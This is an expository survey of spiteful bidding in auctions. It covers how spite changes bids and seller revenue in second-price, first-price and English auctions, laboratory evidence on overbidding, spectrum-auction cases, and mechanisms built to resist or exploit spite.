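In the second-price auction, a bidder who values the item at 0.4 bids 0.5. If her rival follows the same rule, then 12 percent of the time his valuation is between 0.28 and 0.4, and she wins but pays more than the item is worth to her. She accepts this risk because in the 60 percent of cases where she loses, her overbid makes him pay 0.1 more.

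In a second-price auction, spiteful bidders with low valuations overbid most because they are the most likely to lose and so to set the price. In a first-price auction, spite raises bids most among bidders with high valuations.

Brandt and colleagues call it surprising that a bidder's bid in a second-price auction doesn't depend on the number of bidders. This happens because bidding slightly more matters only when all but one of her rivals have bid less, so she is in effect bidding against one person, however many others there are.

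### Which auction earns more

The price in the second-price auction comes from the bidder with the lower valuation, which averages 1/3. In the first-price auction it comes from the bidder with the higher valuation, which averages 2/3. Putting these averages into the two formulas gives the seller's expected revenue:

| α | Second-price | First-price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
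| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

First-price and second-price auctions raise the same revenue when bidders are selfish, a standard result known as revenue equivalence. With even slight spite, the second-price auction earns more, because a losing bidder can raise the price the winner pays. Revenues are equal again only when α is 1, meaning that bidders care about nothing but the other's loss. Morgan and colleagues prove that the second-price auction earns more for general distributions of valuations, as long as no bidder minds a rival's gain more than he values his own.

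The difference shrinks with more bidders. With ten bidders and an α of 0.2, the second-price auction earns about 0.85 and the first-price auction 0.83, compared with 0.82 from selfish bidders.

In an English auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. Morgan and colleagues find an equilibrium in which bidders drop out at their true valuations while three or more are active, because someone who leaves at that stage doesn't set the final price. The last two then stay in until the price reaches what they would have bid in a second-price auction. If the valuations are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and α is 0.2, the weakest bidder leaves at 0.4, though she would have bid 0.5 in a sealed second-price auction. The next bidder leaves at 0.67, so the winner pays the same as in a second-price auction.

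The seller's gain depends partly on what bidders know about each other. According to Brandt and colleagues, revealing everyone's valuation lowers revenue in second-price auctions with spiteful bidders and raises it in first-price ones.

Sharma and Sandholm (2010), in *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions*, study two bidders who are not equally spiteful. The more spiteful one bids more aggressively, so the item may go to the bidder who values it less. Sharma and Sandholm also report that the first-price auction earns more than the second-price auction when the bidders' levels of spite differ greatly, for instance when one has a ψ of 0.9 and the other 0.1. This reversal is doubtful because, in their solution, the more spiteful bidder offers up to 0.90 in the first-price auction while the other never offers more than 0.50. The more spiteful bidder could instead bid just over 0.50 and still be sure of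 winning.

### Spite, caution and mistakes

Laboratory participants bid more than theory predicts for selfish bidders, in both first-price and second-price auctions. Morgan and colleagues add that participants overbid far less in English auctions than in sealed second-price ones. The usual explanation for overbidding in first-price auctions is risk aversion, since a cautious bidder bids a little more to be surer of winning. Risk aversion cannot explain bids above the true valuation in a second-price auction, where a selfish bidder does best by bidding her true valuation, whatever her attitude to risk.

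First-price bids alone are not enough to distinguish spite from risk aversion. Morgan and colleagues show that spiteful bidders bid exactly like selfish ones with a common kind of risk aversion, in which a gain of t is worth t to the power 1 − α. Charles Holt and Roger Sherman found that participants in two-bidder auctions bid about two-thirds of their valuations. Spite explains this if α is 0.5, but people would then have to be willing to give up a full unit to destroy one unit of a stranger's gain. Hardly anyone in the bargaining experiments paid that much, even after clear mistreatment, so risk aversion probably explains most of the overbidding in first-price auctions.

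Holt and Sherman's participants bid a larger share of their valuations in first-price auctions, with no fixed addition. This doesn't fit well with the idea that some people simply enjoy winning, because that enjoyment would raise all bids by the same amount, including those of people with very low valuations.

In second-price auctions, the main alternative to spite as an explanation for overbidding is error. Suppose someone with a valuation of 0.4 bids 0.5 against an opponent who bids her own valuation, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The overbidder loses money only if that valuation falls between 0.4 and 0.5, so nine times out of ten she has no loss to learn from. On average, the overbid costs her 0.005 and her opponent 0.055. A spiteful bidder therefore pays about 0.09 per unit of harm, but a careless bidder could make the same bid without noticing the mistake. Georganas,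 Levin and McGee (2016), in *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions*, attribute overbidding to an optimistic error of this kind. Error could also explain why overbids are smaller in English auctions, where a bidder can see the price pass her valuation.

Cooper and Fang, in *Understanding overbidding in second price auctions* (2008), used signals to change what bidders believed about their opponents' valuations. Small and medium overbids were more common when bidders thought the opponent's valuation was close to their own. Cooper and Fang take this as support for a version of the love of winning, since a slightly higher bid might then win the item. Large overbids were more common when bidders thought the opponent's valuation was much higher than their own. A spiteful bidder would target such opponents because they have more to lose and are less likely to let her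 win by accident. But a careless bidder would also have less reason to hold back against them, because the risk of winning at a loss is lower.

*Spite vs. risk* compares spite and risk aversion as explanations for bids in a second-price all-pay auction, in which losers pay their own bids and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The two motives predict different bids in this format. It finds that spite explains the bids better, and that a separate measure of participants' spite is consistent with how they bid.

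### Harm at no cost

Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, let bidders raise the winner's price without the danger of winning by accident. Each of 48 students at Maastricht University took part in 16 three-bidder auctions. Bidders made an initial bid, learned the highest initial bid, and then made a final bid at least as high as their first. The highest final bidder won and paid the second-highest final bid. Anyone who didn't win could buy an identical item afterwards at a fixed price, which limited the disappointment of losing.

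Suppose your initial bid was 60 and the highest was 100. If you don't want to win, you can safely raise your bid to 99. You gain nothing, but the winner may have to pay up to 39 more.

In 383 of the 768 final bids, the bidder was not trying to win and so could choose whether to do harm. Kimbrough and Reiss measured each increase as a share of the largest increase possible without any risk of winning. Nearly 70 percent of the increases were either zero or the maximum. If people had chosen carelessly among bids that were all equally good for them, the increases would have been spread more evenly. People also did not appear to be raising their bids to their true valuations or to the later fixed price.

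Of the 45 students who had a chance to do harm, six never did and five did as much as they could every time. Most of the others were also fairly consistent over the 16 auctions. Men and women behaved alike, and the amount of money at stake made no clear difference.

Thirty-nine of the 45 bidders therefore raised a losing bid at least once. That is a much larger share than harmed others unprovoked in the moonlighting game, where doing so meant losing points. Because bidders gave up nothing to harm others here, Kimbrough and Reiss's experiment shows that many people have some taste for it, but not how much they would give up to do it.

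### Is it ever reciprocity?

Kimbrough and Reiss ruled out reciprocity by designing the experiment so that participants could not know whether anyone had hurt them. Participants learned the highest bid but not the second-highest, and the final price might have come from ordinary competition. Kimbrough and Reiss also collected all initial bids before giving any feedback, so no participant could justify a bid as a way to teach others not to start too high. The results are good evidence that participants were spiteful from the start.

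In most other auction experiments, a high bid could reflect either spite or reciprocity, because even an honest bid can look unkind under the measures of kindness that Bierbrauer and Netzer use. With two valuations uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an honest rival in a second-price auction leaves the other bidder an average gain of 1/6. He could have left her 1/2 by always bidding 0. Even if we count his most harmful plans, which leave her nothing, the midpoint between the most and least he could leave her is 1/4. Honest bidding leaves her less than that, so a sufficiently reciprocal bidder would overbid in return.

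Nishimura, Cason and colleagues (2007), in *Spite and Counter-Spite in Auctions*, come closest to observing retaliation between bidders directly. Each bidder in their study knows the other's valuation. The model predicts that the bidder with the lower valuation overbids to hurt the other, who responds by bidding below his own valuation. In the clock example, he might bid 60 instead of 100. If she has bid 59, he still wins and pays 59. But if she has bid 80, she wins and pays 60 for a clock worth 40 to her.

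The published version, *Spite and reciprocity in auctions*, reports experimental evidence broadly consistent with the model. Weaker bidders overbid more often than stronger ones. However, the model assumes that bidders already want their rivals to earn less. Such a bidder might underbid without any change of feeling, and even a selfish bidder might underbid to discourage overbids. The study therefore shows behavior that looks like retaliation, but not that a provocation caused the wish to hurt.

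Morgan and colleagues suggest a further experiment in which active bidders would compete either with passive participants, whose bids the rules set at half their valuations, or with computers that bid in the same way. Passive participants don't choose their bids, so those bids can't be unkind. More aggressive bidding against them than against computers would therefore point to spite. Adding opponents who choose their own bids would then show how much anger depends on being treated badly.

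### Rivals who meet again

Companies can have a business reason to make a competitor pay more. In a 1967 book on auctions that Morgan and colleagues quote, Ralph Cassady advised buyers to concentrate on the items they wanted but noted that they might also bid to force up a competitor's price. A telephone company that overpays for radio frequencies may have less money for its network. A rival that bids up the price because it expects to win customers as a result is trying to increase its own material payoff, later and in another market, so it isn't spiteful in the sense used so far.

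*Asymmetric-valued Spectrum Auction and Competition in Wireless Broadband Services* (2013) models two companies bidding for a better and a worse block of frequencies. The winner can gain a dominant position, and the paper calls bidding extra for this reason spiteful. It mentions that German Telekom kept raising its bid to prevent competitors from getting spectrum.

Aradhye and colleagues begin with three more recent cases. In August 2020, three groups bid for 5G frequencies in Israel. Cellcom paid 30 percent more than Pelephone for an inferior set of frequencies. Its chief executive wrote that evening, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us". Cellcom had gone to court, arguing that the rules allowed spiteful bidding, but the appeal failed. In Switzerland's 2012 auction, Sunrise paid 34 percent more than Swisscom for an inferior set. Austria's 2013 auction raised 2 billion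 euros, which surprised the regulator. One of its directors, Georg Serentschy, blamed the bidders' consistently offensive strategy.

Winners can pay unequal prices even when no one wants to hurt a competitor. Many spectrum auctions charge each winner roughly what the others would have paid for the same frequencies. Suppose a large and a small company each win one of two identical blocks, and a second block would be worth 50 to the large company and 20 to the small one. If both bid honestly, the small company pays 50 and the large one pays 20. The cases show that the rules allow costly harm and that at least one loser believed it was deliberate. They can't establish whether the bids came from anger, commercial rivalry, or honest bidding by a company that wanted a lot of spectrum.

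### Offers that a rival cannot spoil

Aradhye and colleagues doubt that shareholders would let a company lose money just to inflict a larger loss on a competitor. They therefore assume that bidders put their own payoffs first and harm competitors only when doing so doesn't reduce those payoffs. Bidders can get this chance in combinatorial clock auctions, where they first respond to rising prices and then submit sealed bids for whole packages. A company can sometimes make a sealed bid that guarantees the package it has already secured. Further bids then can't win it anything else, but they can raise what its competitors pay.

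To survive this behaviour, a mechanism has to make honest bidding what Aradhye and colleagues call a spite-free Nash equilibrium. For every combination of valuations, no bidder may have another bid that does either of the following:

- It raises her own payoff.
- It leaves her own payoff unchanged, lowers somebody else's and raises nobody's.

The second-price auction fails the second test. In the clock example, the losing bidder can raise her bid from 40 to 99 at no cost to herself, which makes the winner pay 59 more.

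For a single item, they prove that the only individually rational mechanisms that pass both tests are threshold mechanisms. The seller fixes the order of the bidders and a price for each in advance, then offers them the item in turn. The first bidder to accept their price gets it.

To keep bidders from gaining by lying, the seller must fix each bidder's price and the order of priority among bidders in advance. If the winner's price depended on a losing bid, the loser could raise it without paying anything. If it depended on the winner's own bid, he would understate his valuation. The order matters when two bidders are both willing to pay their prices. Both would gain by winning, so each would exaggerate if the seller chose the higher bid. A fixed order removes that incentive.

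These requirements lead to two impossibility results. A mechanism is symmetric if swapping two people's bids also swaps their outcomes, and the only symmetric mechanism that meets the requirements never sells the item, because any sale depends on who is first in line. A mechanism is efficient, in the sense used here, if the item never goes to someone who bid less than a loser, and the only efficient mechanism that meets the requirements also never sells. Sales can be inefficient because, for example, a bidder who is first in line with a price of 50 can buy the item when it is worth 60 to him and 90 to another bidder.

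The first result holds only if the mechanism doesn't use chance. A seller could charge everyone the same price and draw the bidders' order by lot before the bidding. This would treat all bidders alike before the draw, and nobody could use a bid to hurt anyone else for free. It wouldn't help with efficiency, since the person with the lower valuation may still come first.

Aradhye and colleagues also impose the strict condition that honesty be the best choice even for a bidder who knows every other bid. If a bidder knew only that her rival's valuation might be anything between 0 and 100, any bid above her own valuation could win and leave her with a loss. A bidder unwilling to lose any money to hurt others would then bid honestly in an ordinary second-price auction. The case for threshold mechanisms is strongest when bidders can work out which bids are certain to lose, as they sometimes can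 in the last stage of a combinatorial clock auction.

### What the fixed order costs the seller

With two bidders and valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can find the best prices by working backwards from the offer to the second bidder. That bidder accepts a price t with probability 1 − t, so the seller's expected revenue from the offer is t(1 − t). This is largest at t = 0.5, where it equals 0.25.

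If the first bidder refuses, the seller can still expect that 0.25. The expected revenue from charging the first bidder t is therefore

t(1 − t) + 0.25t

Expected revenue is largest when t is 0.625, where it equals 0.625 × 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.25, or about 0.39. The seller quotes the first bidder the higher price because she can still sell to another customer if the first refuses.

With selfish bidders, the seller earns the most from a second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5. A quarter of the time both valuations exceed the minimum, and the price then averages 2/3. Half the time only one does, and the winner pays 0.5. Expected revenue is 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12, or about 0.42. Immunity to spite therefore costs the seller about 6 percent of that revenue.

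With ten bidders, the best threshold mechanism starts at a price of 0.86 and earns about 0.74, while a second-price auction with selfish bidders would earn about 0.82. Aradhye and colleagues show that this loss eventually disappears as the number of bidders grows, because someone is then almost certain to accept a price close to 1.

A seller may not want immunity. If two bidders have an α of 0.2, a second-price auction without a minimum price earns 0.44, more than either 0.39 or 0.42. Immunity is more useful to a regulator who wants companies to take part and still have money to build their networks.

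The theorem covers only one item, but spectrum auctions usually sell many licences. With several different items, a bidder who is indifferent between two can take the one that a competitor wants. Aradhye and colleagues find a mechanism that works for identical items, provided that no bidder values an additional item more than the previous one. The seller approaches bidders in a fixed order and offers each his or her own fixed price per item, and each bidder buys as many items as are worth that price.

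### Paying the loser as well as charging the winner

Bartling and Netzer's externality-robust auction avoids the fixed order by adjusting the payments in a second-price auction, as in the subsidized sale between a buyer and a seller.

In the second-price auction with two bidders and uniform valuations, an honest selfish bidder with valuation v wins with probability v and pays v/2 on average when he wins, so he expects to gain v²/2. The adjusted rules give him that amount whether he wins or loses. The highest bidder pays his own bid, as in a first-price auction, and each bidder receives a bonus of b²/2, where b is that bidder's own bid.

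Suppose the valuations are 0.4 and 0.9. The stronger bidder wins, pays 0.9 and gets a bonus of 0.405, while the weaker bidder gets a bonus of 0.08. If the weaker bidder raises her bid to 0.8, the seller pays her a larger bonus, but the winner's payoff doesn't change. If she bids 0.95 and wins the item, the stronger bidder still gets 0.405.

A bidder who doesn't know the other's valuation has no reason to exaggerate. With valuation v and bid b, the bidder's expected payoff is vb − b²/2, which is largest when b equals v. The item therefore goes to the bidder who values it most, and the seller earns an average of 1/3, as in the second-price auction with selfish bidders. If the seller applied the same adjustment to an auction with a minimum price of 0.5, average revenue would be 5/12.

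Bartling and Netzer compared their auction with the second-price auction in the laboratory. Participants overbid in the second-price auction, and the overbidding largely disappeared under the adjusted rules, as expected if bidders are spiteful. Error is a less natural explanation, at least with two bidders whose valuations are uniformly distributed, because overbidding by a given amount against an honest opponent costs the same on average under both rules.

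The auction is efficient and symmetric. This is consistent with the impossibility results because the auction pays losers and requires honesty to be the best choice only on average over the rival's possible bids. If the weaker bidder knew that her rival would bid 0.9, she would bid almost 0.9 herself to collect a bonus of about 0.4. Aradhye and colleagues allow no payments to bidders and require honesty to be the best choice even for a bidder who knows the other bids.

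### Earning money from spite

*Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders* (Tang and Sandholm, 2012) looks for the auction that earns the seller the most, rather than one that makes spite harmless. This auction also sometimes pays losers, but only when another bidder gets the item.

Chen and Micali (2016), in *Auction Revenue in the General Spiteful Utility Model*, point out that a spiteful person can be unhappy even if she stays out of the auction, because a rival may get the item for free. It is therefore unclear what the seller has to offer to persuade her to take part.

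Suppose two bidders have uniform valuations and a ψ of 0.25, and the seller must give each of them an expected utility of at least zero. A bidder with a valuation near zero will almost certainly lose, so the seller has to compensate her for watching the other bidder profit. His expected revenue is therefore at most about 0.37, less than he could get from selfish bidders.

Now suppose the seller may tell each bidder that the other will get the item free if she refuses to take part. The free item would be worth 0.5 to the other on average, and she minds this as much as losing 0.125 of her own money. The seller can therefore charge each bidder about 0.17 more than before. Each gets about 0.04 of satisfaction from the other's extra payment, so paying leaves her no worse off than refusing. Expected revenue rises to about 0.70, which is more than the item is worth on average even to the bidder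 who values it most.

The three designs differ because they solve different problems:

| | Threshold mechanism | Externality-robust auction | Optimal auction for spiteful bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Prevent free harm, even if bidders know each other's bids | Keep the efficient outcome whatever the bidders' spite | Earn the most for the seller |
| **Can losers receive money?** | No | Yes | Yes |
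| **What the seller needs to know** | Nothing, though good prices depend on likely valuations | How likely each valuation is | How likely each valuation is and how spiteful the bidders are |

A seller who knows little about the bidders can still use a threshold mechanism, but the item may not go to the bidder who values it most. The externality-robust auction gives it to that bidder if everyone agrees on how likely each valuation is. To profit from spite, the seller also has to know how strong it is. If the seller in the last example threatened two selfish bidders in the same way, they would not take part.
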